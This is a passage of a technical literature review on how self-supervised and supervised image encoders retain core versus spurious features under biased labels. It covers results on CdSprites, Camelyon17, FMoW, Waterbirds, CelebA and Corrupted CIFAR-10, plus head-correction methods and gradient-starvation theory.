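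The biased head behaves this way because the digit predicts the label of every training image. A head that uses only the digit has almost no loss, which leaves no errors for the vehicle features to correct. The labels also contain no evidence that the vehicle is the core feature, since the same images and labels would fit a task in which the digit determined the label. No training method could distinguish these two tasks from the data alone, so the result isn't a failing specific to self-supervised learning. Reaching 86.1% therefore requires some unbiased labelled images. At a bias ratio of 99.5%, the labels would contain some evidence about the core feature, and other studies have fitted biased heads under such conditions.

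The supervised encoder's low retention score is not due to its smaller network. Shi and colleagues tuned each method separately and chose a narrower network for supervised learning than for the self-supervised methods, but the plain autoencoder used the same narrow network and still reached 81.1% on vehicles. The self-supervised encoders also did not depend on image alterations that hide the spurious feature. On CdSprites, Shi and colleagues left out colour distortion because they also wanted to measure how well the encoders retained colour. The encoders could therefore use colour to match two views, but they still captured shape to varying degrees, with scores of 91.1% for BYOL, 87.8% for SimCLR and 69.2% for SimSiam. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that self-supervised tasks reward an encoder for describing its input and not just for predicting the label.

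### Weaker correlations on CdSprites

The supervised encoder is at a disadvantage on CdSprites only when the correlation is perfect. Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment at r = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. At each value, unbiased heads did equally well on the supervised and self-supervised encoders, with perfect or near-perfect accuracy on shape. The autoencoders stayed at about 50% throughout, so bias doesn't explain their low accuracy. They don't seem to represent shape in a form that a linear head can use.

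These values leave out the bias ratios that matter most for the experiments with auxiliary tasks. If the images that break the rule get a random colour, r = 0.75 with three colours corresponds to a bias ratio of about 83%. Zhao and colleagues tested Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ratios from 95% to 99.5%. We therefore can't tell from the CdSprites results whether the self-supervised advantage appears suddenly at 100% or builds up between 83% and 100%.

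### Tissue scans and satellite images

Shi and colleagues also used two datasets of real images. Camelyon17 contains tissue scans from several hospitals, and the model must detect breast cancer in scans from a hospital absent from the training data. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of site, such as golf courses and wind farms, from five regions of the world. The FMoW score is the model's accuracy in the region where it does worst, so a "group" here is a region rather than a combination of label and spurious feature.

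The original datasets have no single spurious feature of known strength. Shi and colleagues therefore made versions in which the place predicts the label, with r setting how strongly. At r = 1 on Camelyon17, all healthy tissue comes from two hospitals and all cancerous tissue from a third. On FMoW, all golf courses are in the Americas, all wind farms are in Asia, and so on. The versions with r = 0 and r = 0.5 have as many images as the version with r = 1, so the amount of data does not explain differences between them. The test data stay the same, except that Shi and colleagues use a tenth of them to fit the "unbiased" head. This head is only approximately unbiased on these datasets, because the test images differ from the training images in more than the spurious correlation.

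| Training data | U, self-supervised | U, supervised | B, self-supervised | B, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, original | 89.8% | 86.8% | 81.0% | 79.4% |
| Camelyon17, r = 0.5 | 85.7% | 81.5% | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| Camelyon17, r = 1 | 80.9% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 67.5% |
| FMoW, original | 29.6% | 35.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| FMoW, r = 0.5 | 30.0% | 32.3% | 23.3% | 26.3% |
| FMoW, r = 1 | 26.9% | 25.7% | 19.7% | 20.4% |

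With the unbiased head, the self-supervised lead on Camelyon17 grows from 4.2 points at a correlation of r = 0.5 to 7.5 points at r = 1. On FMoW, supervised learning leads by 6.0 points on the original data and by 2.3 at r = 0.5, but trails by 1.2 at r = 1. In their text, Shi and colleagues report gaps at r = 1 of 10 points on Camelyon17 and 2 on FMoW, which do not match their tables. They give only a plot for r = 0, but all types of encoder lose accuracy as r increases from 0.

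Shi and colleagues stress that even on the original FMoW data, the supervised encoder has a much higher shift sensitivity than the self-supervised encoders, 37.7 points against 9.1. This comparison favors the self-supervised encoders because their accuracy on data like the training data is only 38.7%, against 73.3% for the supervised encoder, and so has less room to fall. A model that guessed at random everywhere would have a shift sensitivity of zero. The same problem appears in the supervised encoder's results. As the correlation on FMoW rises, its shift sensitivity falls from 37.7 to 25.1 to 12.3, while its accuracy on the test data gets worse. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in sensitivity to lower accuracy on the biased data.

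The results with biased heads are mixed. On FMoW, supervised learning stays ahead in all three rows, though by less than a point at r = 1. On Camelyon17, the self-supervised encoders have no advantage at r = 0.5 but lead by 9.3 points at r = 1. That lead is the only evidence in these experiments that better features can help a classifier even when its head learns from heavily biased labels. It is weak evidence, because the supervised accuracy and linear head bias at r = 1 have standard deviations of 6 and 8 points over ten runs. The test scans also come from a new hospital, so they don't set the core feature directly against the spurious one the way a green zero does. At r = 1 on Camelyon17, the autoencoders have the highest accuracy of all with an unbiased head (83.1%) but the lowest with a biased one (65.1%), so the two measures can diverge widely.

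### What supervised encoders retain on photographs

Kirichenko and colleagues found that supervised training mostly keeps the core feature on the standard benchmarks, although the synthetic results suggest that it discards this feature when an easier one is available. Their method, called last-layer retraining or deep feature reweighting, fits a new last layer by logistic regression to held-out images, with equal numbers from every group. On Waterbirds, this layer has 2,048 input features but only about 500 training images, so they add a penalty that sets many weights to zero and average ten fits on different balanced subsets.

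The new head also raised worst-group accuracy on two datasets other than Waterbirds. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, and from 55.6% to 70.1% on a different version of the toxic comments dataset that Kulkarni and colleagues used.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a Waterbirds network without fitting a new head. They trained it only on images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the background of the test images with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The network could recognise the birds, but conflicting backgrounds overrode the bird features in its predictions.

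How much of this is due to training on the biased labels? Kirichenko and colleagues' networks started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet contains many birds on many backgrounds. They checked by varying the starting point:

| Encoder | Waterbirds, original head | Waterbirds, new head | CelebA, original head | CelebA, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet weights, then biased data | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
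| Random weights, then biased data | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet weights only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, most of the retained information comes from ImageNet. An encoder trained only on ImageNet reaches 88.7%, while one trained only on the biased Waterbirds data reaches 53.9%, perhaps because the dataset is small. CelebA is better evidence for Kirichenko and colleagues' claim, since an encoder that started from random weights and learned only from the biased labels still reaches 85.0%.

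They also removed the blond men from CelebA before training the encoder, and a new head still reached 89.0%. Even without those men, gender and hair color are less strongly correlated than the perfectly correlated features in Shi and colleagues' synthetic data. Dark-haired women remain in the training set, so a network can't label hair correctly from gender alone.

### When the two findings agree

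Kirichenko and colleagues ran their own version of MNIST-CIFAR, with cars and trucks, and the two studies agree there. They report the strength of the bias as a percentage correlation, but their 50% means a balanced dataset, so the figures are bias ratios. At 95% and 99%, a head trained on balanced data classified vehicles from the supervised features almost as accurately as a network trained on the vehicle images alone. At 100%, its accuracy was about the same as with features from an encoder trained only on the digits, which gave 61.4% accuracy on vehicles.

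A perfect correlation does less damage when the core feature is simpler. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on a version of MNIST with five colours and five classes, each a pair of digits. When colour and class were uncorrelated, the network's worst-group accuracy was 94.5%.

| Bias ratio | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
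| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Even at 100%, a classifier using the features reaches 77.3% accuracy. Some of that accuracy may have little to do with what the network learned about the label, because a classifier can recognize simple shapes from features learned for another purpose. In a related experiment with two digits per image, features from an encoder trained only to tell 0 from 1 let a classifier tell 7 from 9 with 92.5% accuracy.

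Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that a new head can recover the core feature if the correlation is imperfect or if the core feature is not too much harder than the spurious one. This is compatible with Shi and colleagues' results, in which the supervised encoder fails on the synthetic data only at r = 1. However, at 99.5% correlation in the table, a new head already scores 14 points below what the network achieves on unbiased data, so supervised features can lose part of the core feature before the correlation becomes perfect. A pretext task would have room to help there, although neither study tested one on these digits.

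Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, give a condition that depends on noise. In their mathematical model, the label is a core signal plus noise with standard deviation η_core, and in training the spurious feature is the label plus noise with standard deviation η_spu. The predictor with the lowest training error gives the core feature the share

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

of the weight, and the spurious feature the rest. If the core noise is half the spurious noise, α is 0.8; if it is twice the spurious noise, α is 0.2. A new head then has to amplify the faint core signal, and it amplifies the spurious noise mixed in with it. If the spurious feature has no noise at all and the core feature has some, α is zero.

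Waterbirds is a favourable case in this account, because the species labels are essentially free of noise while 5% of the backgrounds don't match the label. When Ye and colleagues added more noise to the core feature than to the spurious one in paired images like MNIST-CIFAR, training on the biased labels made ImageNet features worse, as measured with a new head. They propose picking out some features without labels, for instance by contrastive learning, freezing them, and training the rest with labels. When the noise was large, this raised accuracy, again measured with a new head, by up to 4.5 points on two standard datasets. Because both results were measured with a new head, they are evidence about what the features retain.

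### What a new head can and cannot fix

The benefit of last-layer retraining comes more from balanced data than from retraining itself. Earlier work had reported gains even when the new head learned from data as imbalanced as the original training set, which would make retraining useful to someone who has only biased labels. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) separately varied the balance of the data used to train the encoder and the new head, while keeping the dataset sizes fixed. The new head clearly beat plain training only when its data were better balanced than the encoder's, and it did worse when its data were less balanced. Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to steps that improved the balance indirectly, such as giving more weight to images the original network misclassified.

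The scale of the features also affects which ones a head uses. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse the usual way of fitting a head, which adds a penalty on large weights to the classification loss. They rewrite the penalty as

τ Σ v_k² / λ_k,

where λ_k is the variance of the features along direction k, v_k is the head's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance, and τ is the strength of the penalty. A direction with 100 times the variance of another costs one hundredth as much to use for the same effect on the prediction. If the background of a bird picture accounts for more of the variance than the bird, the head will favour the background for that reason alone.

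Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the features so that every direction has the same variance. It requires neither unbiased labels nor knowledge of the spurious feature. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which negation words are the spurious feature, perhaps because those words don't correspond to high-variance directions. A linear head's bias therefore comes partly from the scale of the features, not only from biased labels. Holstege and colleagues' main experiments used supervised encoders, so we don't yet know whether whitening would help a biased head use the additional features that a pretext task provides.

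Even a head fitted to balanced data may still use the spurious feature. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training data have a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. The new head raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%. Le and colleagues report the rise to 85.8% as the worst-group gain because they track the group that was worst before retraining. By the usual definition, the lowest accuracy in any group, worst-group accuracy rose only from 64.4% to 77.7%.

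The patch still affects the new head's predictions. Accuracy is higher on lesions with a patch than on those without, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 points for malignant ones. Le and colleagues had to paste the patches onto the malignant images, so the head may partly be recognising pasted patches. They also mapped which image regions activate individual features. Some features respond only to the lesion and some only to the patch, and the new head mostly drops the patch features. Others respond to the lesion when it is alone but switch to the patch when there is one. The maps cover only a few examples, and Le and colleagues warn that such maps can be inaccurate. If the maps are accurate, balanced labels are not enough to stop the head from relying on the patch. A linear head gives each mixed feature a single weight, so it can't use the lesion information without the patch information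 unless another feature cancels the patch out.

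## Experiments that fit the classifier to biased labels after pretraining

Someone who has only a biased dataset can pretrain an encoder on its images and then fit a head to its labels. Classifiers built this way still rely heavily on the spurious feature, and results differ on whether they rely on it more or less than classifiers trained with ordinary supervision. Much of this reliance comes from the head, since giving bias-conflicting images more weight while fitting it can raise accuracy on them by more than 20 points without changing the encoder.

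### Four pretext tasks on Corrupted CIFAR-10

In *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used Corrupted CIFAR-10 at bias ratios from 95% to 99.5%. They pretrained a ResNet-50 for 1,000 epochs on about 45,000 images, froze it, and fitted a linear head to the same images and their biased labels. At a ratio of 99.5%, only 228 of the images are bias-conflicting. The test images are corrupted at random, so the scores measure unbiased accuracy.

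They compared SimCLR and SimSiam with two other pretext tasks. Barlow Twins makes the features of two views agree while keeping different features uncorrelated, and DINO is a form of self-distillation. The number after each arrow in the table is the accuracy with a sampling method that Zhu and colleagues propose.

| Pretext task | ρ = 95% | ρ = 98% | ρ = 99% | ρ = 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 44.1 → 48.0 | 36.6 → 40.5 | 29.7 → 31.6 | 23.0 → 24.2 |
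| Barlow Twins | 47.8 → 51.5 | 37.7 → 41.0 | 30.4 → 34.3 | 22.1 → 25.1 |
| SimSiam | 21.2 → 24.0 | 17.7 → 19.4 | 15.5 → 16.5 | 13.5 → 14.7 |
| DINO | 52.8 → 54.7 | 42.4 → 44.9 | 36.1 → 38.8 | 30.3 → 32.9 |

All four lose accuracy as the bias ratio rises, so leaving the labels out of pretraining doesn't protect the classifier. The scores can't be used to tell whether the loss comes from the encoder or the head, because a higher ratio affects the training data of both. Zhu and colleagues didn't fit a head to unbiased data on the same encoders, which would have separated the two effects.

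The pretext task also matters a great deal. At 95%, DINO reaches 52.8% and SimSiam 21.2%. SimSiam's features may be poor in general, not just biased, but we can't tell without a score for unbiased training data.

Zhu and colleagues didn't train a plain classifier either, so their study can't show whether pretraining helps. Borrowing a baseline from another paper is risky because scores for plain training vary widely between papers. Compared with Nam and colleagues' plain-training scores, SimCLR is about a point behind at 95% and 5 to 7 points ahead at the higher ratios. But plain-training scores at 98% differ by as much as SimCLR's apparent lead, from 27.7% in Zhao and colleagues' experiments to 34.2% in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2022). On Colored MNIST at 99.5%, the scores in those two papers were 45.4% and 13.6%, respectively.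 Networks, training lengths and starting weights also differ between papers, and Zhu and colleagues used a mix of corruptions without snow or fog.

The same caution applies to Zhu and colleagues' comparison with a supervised method called Just Train Twice (JTT). JTT trains a network, then trains again with more weight on the images that the first network misclassified. Zhu and colleagues write that their sampling method beats JTT, but they list JTT's scores in rising order (24.7%, 26.9%, 33.4% and 42.2%), which makes sense only if the list runs from the strongest bias to the weakest. If it does, the sampling method leads by 5 to 7 points at the three lower ratios and trails by half a point at 99.5%.

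### Sampling slowly learned images more often

Nam and colleagues found that networks trained with labels learn bias-conflicting images later than bias-aligned ones. Zhu and colleagues found the same delay in encoders trained without labels. They measured how similar an encoder's features are for two altered views of one image. This similarity rises during training, and rises faster for bias-aligned images under all four pretext tasks.

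The encoder gets no labels marking which images are bias-conflicting, so the delay must come from the images themselves. If 99.5% of trucks are pixelated, the encoder trains on thousands of pixelated trucks but only about two dozen others. Zhu and colleagues argue that the encoder can also lower its loss on the majority by representing only the easiest feature, which is called feature suppression.

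Their method, learning-speed aware sampling, trains on the slow images more often. It keeps a running average s of each image's similarity score and chooses the image for a batch with a probability proportional to

h(s) = max(0, s* − γ(s − s*)).

The threshold s* is a low percentile of the training set's scores, and γ, which they set to 10, controls how steeply the weight changes. If the threshold is 0.60, an image with a score of 0.60 has a weight of 0.60, one learned more slowly, with a score of 0.55, has a weight of 1.10, and one learned faster, with a score of 0.63, has a weight of 0.30. At 0.66 and above, the weight is zero, so the encoder stops training on the image until a later update raises its weight.

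Accuracy rose in all 16 comparisons, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The head learns from the same biased labels with or without the new sampling, so the improvement must come from the encoder. This is some evidence that better features help a classifier even when nothing corrects the head for the bias, but the gains are small and Zhu and colleagues report no standard deviations. With SimCLR, the gain shrinks from 3.9 points at 95% to 1.2 at 99.5%, perhaps because repeating the same 228 images adds little variety.

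They also tested hair colour on CelebA with SimCLR. The share of blond men that the classifier recognised rose only from 37.2% to 38.9%, compared with about 90% of blond women. Yet the classifier ranks men by hair colour quite well, scoring the blond man higher in 95% of pairs of one blond and one dark-haired man. The features therefore contain information about hair colour, and the head uses some of it, but most blond men still score below the cutoff for "blond". On chest X-rays, where patients over 90 are less likely to have a clear scan, the share of their clear scans that the classifier recognised rose from 31.6% to 34.8%.

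### Comparisons with plain training on faces

Park and colleagues compared SimCLR with plain training on three tasks. Two use UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, with a bias ratio of about 90%. In one, the network predicts gender, and the spurious feature is age, since most of the females are children and most of the males are adults. In the other, it predicts whether a person is white, and the spurious feature is gender. The third task is to detect heavy makeup in CelebA, where the spurious feature is again gender. The table gives accuracy on bias-conflicting test images.

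| Training | Gender (spurious: age) | Race (spurious: gender) | Makeup (spurious: gender) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 45.4% | 65.7% | 54.2% |
| SimCLR, then a linear head | 36.4% | 56.3% | 46.9% |
| SimCLR, head reweighted using its own errors | 53.0% | 58.3% | 50.1% |
| SimCLR, head reweighted using a more biased encoder | 59.5% | 63.7% | 58.4% |

SimCLR with an ordinary head scored 7 to 9 points lower than plain training. On two of the three tasks, it classified fewer than half of the bias-conflicting images correctly, which is worse than guessing between two answers. SimSiam did worse than SimCLR on every task.

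This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretext task, because plain training fit the whole network to the labels, while the SimCLR method fit only the last layer to them. Both networks also started from ImageNet weights, so neither learned its features from biased images alone.

With labels for only 10% of the CelebA images, the gap between SimCLR and plain training on makeup almost disappeared (50.5% versus 51.5%). Park and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network after pretraining in this experiment, so the near-tie could come from the fine-tuning or from the shortage of labels. On hair colour, with the same share of labels, worst-group accuracy was much lower with SimCLR (12.8%) than with plain training (30.8%).

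*Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite result on makeup. It used a frozen encoder pretrained with BYOL, which trains one network to predict the features that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from another view of the same image (*Bootstrap your own latent*, 2020). A small classifier on top, trained without correction for bias, scored 39.5% on bias-conflicting images, compared with 33.8% for plain training. The two papers' self-supervised scores differ by about 7 points but their plain-training scores differ by 20, so the disagreement comes mostly from the baseline.

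In Kim and colleagues' paper, too, the comparison depends on the baseline. For hair colour, their self-supervised classifier is more accurate on bias-conflicting images than one plainly trained network (66.8% versus 52.5%). But its worst-group accuracy is 38.5%, below the 47.2% they list for a larger plainly trained network.

On Kim and colleagues' other datasets, the self-supervised encoder with an uncorrected classifier always beat plain training. The largest gain was on BAR, a set of photographs of human actions in which the place is the spurious feature. Accuracy on bias-conflicting images rose from 35.3% to 60.9%. On NICO, which has animals in various settings, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 52.2%. But Kim and colleagues started the encoders for these two small datasets from ImageNet weights and don't say whether the plainly trained networks started from them too, so the gains may come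 from the ImageNet images. They trained the encoders for CelebA and ImageNet-9 from scratch. On ImageNet-9, a nine-class subset of ImageNet in which texture is the spurious feature, unbiased accuracy rose from 88.8% to 93.2%.

### What the image alterations remove

Park and colleagues left Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds out of their comparison because they had observed that SimCLR models were already invariant to the spurious features in those datasets. They report no scores for these models. If they are right, their comparison covers only datasets on which SimCLR does poorly, and its results would have looked better on a wider set.

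SimCLR's colour distortion probably explains the difference, because it makes colour less useful for matching two views. Park and colleagues also converted some views to greyscale. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) gives a mathematical account of this idea, in which altering the views helps by breaking the link between their spurious features. In its experiments, cropping alone left many colour features in the network, and supervised training produced many more colour features than contrastive learning did.

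Cropping an image or changing its colours doesn't make a child look like an adult, so the encoder can still use age to match the views. Colour changes can also hide the core feature. The label in CelebA is hair colour, so Kim and colleagues changed only brightness and contrast on that dataset.

SimCLR's invariance is probably also less complete than Park and colleagues suggest. If its features contained no trace of the corruption, a head could not use it, and accuracy would hardly depend on the bias ratio. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell from 44.1% to 23.0% as the bias ratio changed. However, they had left blurring out of the alterations because it resembles some of the corruptions, so training did less to make their encoders invariant to those corruptions.

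One of Park and colleagues' own experiments supports the same conclusion. They pretrained an encoder with SimCLR on digits with random background colours, then fitted a linear head to digits with a bias ratio of 99.5%. The classifier got 99.8% of bias-aligned test digits right but only 70.0% of bias-conflicting ones. If the features had not encoded colour, the two scores would have been about equal.

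### Correcting only the head

The encoder in the digit experiment never saw biased data, so the experiment also isolates the effect of fitting the head to biased data. When Park and colleagues fitted the head to unbiased data instead, accuracy on bias-conflicting digits was 26 points higher, at 96.1%. Even pretraining on unbiased data therefore doesn't guarantee a classifier that ignores colour.

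To correct the head on faces, they gave more weight to training images that were likely to be bias-conflicting. In the simpler version, they fit a head, assumed that the images it misclassified were bias-conflicting, and fit a new head with those images counting 5 to 10 times as much. On the gender task, this raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images from 36.4% to 53.0%. But unbiased accuracy fell from 66.3% to 64.6%, so the new head lost more accuracy on bias-aligned images than it gained on bias-conflicting ones.

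The full version, called DeFund, finds the images with a second encoder that is biased on purpose. In addition to the SimCLR loss, this encoder minimises

−Σ C_ij²,

where C_ij is the correlation between features i and j and the sum runs over all pairs of different features. The term rewards features for duplicating one another, which leaves less room for anything beyond the easiest information. On the gender task, a head on this encoder misclassified, and so identified, 76% of the bias-conflicting training images, compared with 45% for a head on the ordinary encoder. Reweighting with these images raised accuracy on bias-conflicting test images to 59.5% and unbiased accuracy to 70.6%. Park and colleagues chose their settings by looking at accuracy on bias-conflicting test images, so these scores are somewhat optimistic.

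They also reweighted the true bias-conflicting images, which requires labels for the spurious feature. With the encoder still frozen, this gave 62.0% accuracy on bias-conflicting images and 78.9% unbiased accuracy, compared with 45.4% and 71.0% for plain training without reweighting. The SimCLR encoder therefore retained much more information about gender than its first head used. The same reweighting might well have improved plain training too, but they didn't try it in this experiment.

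Kim and colleagues found an even larger effect for hair colour on CelebA. Their method estimates which images are bias-conflicting with a committee of 40 small classifiers, each trained on a random subset of 300 images. Such a subset contains two or three blond men on average, so most of the committee learns to rely on gender. The weight of an image x in training the main classifier is

w(x) = 1 / (c(x) + 0.02),

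where c(x) is the share of the committee that classifies the image correctly. An image that every member gets right has a weight of about 1. If half of them get it right the weight is about 2, and if none do it is 50. The members also learn to imitate the main classifier on images outside their own subsets. As the main classifier improves, the committee improves with it, and the weight moves to the images that are still difficult.

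All the classifiers below use the same frozen encoder.

| Training of the main classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain | 38.5% |
| Errors of a single biased classifier count 50 times as much | 64.1% |
| Weights from the committee | 81.3% |
| Weights from a committee that imitates the main classifier | 85.5% |

The 47-point gain comes entirely from how the classifier learns to use the features. Kim and colleagues trained this encoder from scratch on CelebA, so the result doesn't depend on ImageNet. CelebA is a relatively favourable case because it has many dark-haired women. The classifiers also have two layers, so they can combine features in ways a linear head can't.

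### Strong and weak directions in the features

Why does a head leave useful information unused? Zhu and colleagues and Park and colleagues both look for the answer in how strongly the features vary in different directions. Take a matrix with one row for each image and one column for each feature. Its singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure the strength of a set of independent directions, beginning with the strongest. Park and colleagues summarise them by the effective rank,

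R = −Σ σ̄_k log σ̄_k, with σ̄_k = σ_k / Σ_j σ_j.

A low effective rank means a few directions dominate the features. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of log 4, or about 1.39. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, the effective rank drops to 0.17.

Park and colleagues found that the effective rank of classifiers trained with labels falls as the bias ratio rises, on both Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. Relative to the largest singular value, the next few are about as large as in an unbiased network, but the rest fall off much faster. Zhu and colleagues found the same for SimCLR when they compared bias ratios of 95% and 99.5%. With their sampling method, the singular values fell off more slowly. They interpret the directions with small singular values as the ones that contain the core feature.

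Some of this pattern would appear even if the encoder lost no information. Suppose an encoder in a two-class problem represents shape and colour perfectly, each as +1 or −1, and all classes and colours are equally common. If the correlation between shape and colour is r, the features have variance 1 + r along the direction in which the two agree and 1 − r along the direction in which they disagree. Raising the bias ratio from 95% (r = 0.90) to 99.5% (r = 0.99) changes these variances from 1.90 and 0.10 to 1.99 and 0.01, so the ratio between the two singular values grows from about 4 to about 14. Zhu and colleagues calculated their singular values from the biased training images, so the faster decay doesn't prove that the encoder dropped the core feature. Singular values from unbiased images would be better evidence.

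Weak directions are a problem for the head in either case. Zhu and colleagues write the feature matrix as Φ = USVᵀ, where the diagonal of S holds the singular values and the columns of V are the directions. The gradient that trains a linear head is then

Φᵀ(ŷ − y) = VSUᵀ(ŷ − y),

where ŷ is the vector of predicted probabilities and y the vector of labels. S multiplies the error along each direction by its singular value, so the weights on strong directions change fastest. The features then multiply those weights by the singular value again when the head makes a prediction. For the same error, a direction that is ten times weaker therefore changes the predictions a hundred times more slowly.

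In the two-feature example, the head first learns the direction in which shape and colour agree. This gives the two features equal weight, which is enough to classify every bias-aligned image correctly. The head can learn to prefer shape only from the weak direction, and by the time it starts to learn that direction, few errors are left to learn from.

Contrastive pretraining can encode a spurious feature more strongly than the class. The proof in *Views Can Be Deceiving* (2024) models images as points in a network, with stronger links between images that the pretext task tends to confuse. If images that share only the spurious feature have stronger links than images that share only the class, the encoder represents the spurious feature as ±√λ₂ and the class as ±√λ₃, where λ₂ > λ₃.

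### Do stronger directions cause the reliance?

If the imbalance between directions causes the reliance on spurious features, changing the imbalance should change the reliance. Increasing the imbalance did increase the reliance. When Park and colleagues added the term that makes features duplicate one another, SimCLR's accuracy on bias-conflicting faces in the gender task fell from 36.4% to 26.6%, while its accuracy on bias-aligned faces stayed at about 96%. They report that the opposite change, making SimCLR's features less correlated, did not remove the bias, but they give no figures.

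Whitening, which gives all directions the same variance, tests the role of the head more directly. Holstege and colleagues found that the head relied mostly on the strongest directions without whitening and on much weaker ones with it. Whitening also improved worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA, as the spectral account predicts. Scaling each feature separately to the same variance was not enough, because correlated features still combine into strong directions. On Waterbirds, whitening beat separate scaling by 23.6 points.

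Holstege and colleagues also got similar results with a network pretrained using DINO, but they fine-tuned it on the biased labels before fitting the head, so this experiment doesn't test features learned without labels either. In the image experiments, they gave both classes equal total weight, so their baseline head already had some protection against imbalance.

Their mathematical model gives an idea of how much whitening can do. It has a core and a spurious feature with equal noise, plus many irrelevant features, and the spurious feature can have a much larger scale. After whitening, the influence of the two features on the prediction approaches

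core: (ζ − r²) / (ζ² − r²)
spurious: rσ² / (ζ² − r²),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise and ζ = 1 + σ². The scale of the spurious feature has dropped out. With σ = 0.1 and a bias ratio of 90%, the values are 0.97 and 0.02, so the head uses almost only the core feature. At a ratio of 99.5% they are 0.75 and 0.25. Whitening removes the advantage of scale, but a strong enough correlation still makes the head use the spurious feature.

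Weakening the spurious direction during training can harm the classifier. *BiasFlow* (2026) tests a penalty on the share of the features' variance that lies along an estimated spurious direction. On CelebA, across five training methods, worst-group accuracy was 22 to 78 points lower with this penalty than with an alternative that removes differences linked to the spurious feature within each class. The experiment used a single random seed, but the paper's explanation, that the penalty also removed information the classifier needed, is plausible. The same problem arises in the two-feature example, where the strongest direction contains shape as well as colour.

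## Theory of why a pretext task could preserve neglected features

There are several explanations of why a pretext task might preserve a core feature that ordinary training neglects. They rest on different assumptions, and experiments could tell them apart. Most are about which features the encoder retains, and much less about which features a head fitted to biased labels will use.

### Gradient starvation

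Ordinary training changes a network very little in response to an image it already classifies confidently. If colour alone makes the network confident, the classification loss provides little gradient for learning shape. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

A linear model with only two features illustrates the mechanism. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core feature equals y·a in every image, while the spurious feature equals y·b in bias-aligned images and −y·b in bias-conflicting ones, so a and b are the strengths of the two features. The model multiplies the features by weights w_c and w_s and adds the results. Let C = a·w_c and S = b·w_s. The margin m, which is positive when the prediction is correct, is then C + S for bias-aligned images and C − S for bias-conflicting ones.

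The logistic loss on an image is log(1 + e^(−m)). Its slope has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is close to zero when the margin is large. If training starts from zero weights and takes very small steps, the two contributions change at the rates

dC/dt = a² [ ρ/(1 + e^(C+S)) + (1 − ρ)/(1 + e^(C−S)) ]
dS/dt = b² [ ρ/(1 + e^(C+S)) − (1 − ρ)/(1 + e^(C−S)) ].

At the start, every denominator is 2, so the model learns the spurious feature faster whenever b²(2ρ − 1) > a². *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a condition of the same form for a more general model.

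If ρ = 100% and colour is three times as strong as shape (a = 1, b = 3), S is always nine times C. At time 100, the total margin is 6.9 and the model gives the correct label a probability of 99.9%, but shape has contributed only 0.69 of that margin. The factor 1/(1 + e^m), which scales all further learning, has fallen from 1/2 to about 1/1,000. Trained without colour, the same model would have reached C = 4.6 by then. It would classify a colourless digit with 99% confidence, compared with 67% for the model trained on coloured digits. The coloured-digit model is also 99.6% confident in the wrong answer when a digit has the wrong colour.

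At ρ = 99.5%, the model eventually learns shape. Once it classifies the bias-aligned images correctly using colour, most of the remaining loss comes from the bias-conflicting images, whose gradient raises the weight on shape and lowers the weight on colour. The model reaches 99% confidence on bias-aligned images by about time 20 but takes more than ten times as long to classify the bias-conflicting ones correctly. A large network may memorise those few images in the meantime, which removes even this late gradient.

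The gradient from a pretext loss doesn't depend on how well colour predicts the label, so it can keep training the encoder to detect shape, which in this model means raising a. But the weight w_c is in the head, which still learns only from the classification loss. At ρ = 100%, shape's share of the margin is a²/(a² + b²). Doubling a raises that share from 10% to 31%, so colour still decides the prediction whenever the two disagree.

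The published theory is less direct. Tachet des Combes and colleagues studied a feature present in every example of a class and another present in only some. They proved that if the rarer feature appears in 10% of the examples, a network that is 99.99% confident about the common feature is at most 72% confident when only the rarer one is present. They also trained a network on photographs of dogs that they had brightened and photographs of cats that they had darkened. It scored 100% on altered test images but 43.2% on the originals. However, the theorem is about frequency, and frequency alone gives the wrong prediction for biased data. It would predict that a network relies more on shape, which matches the label in every image, than on colour, which matches it in 99.5% of them.

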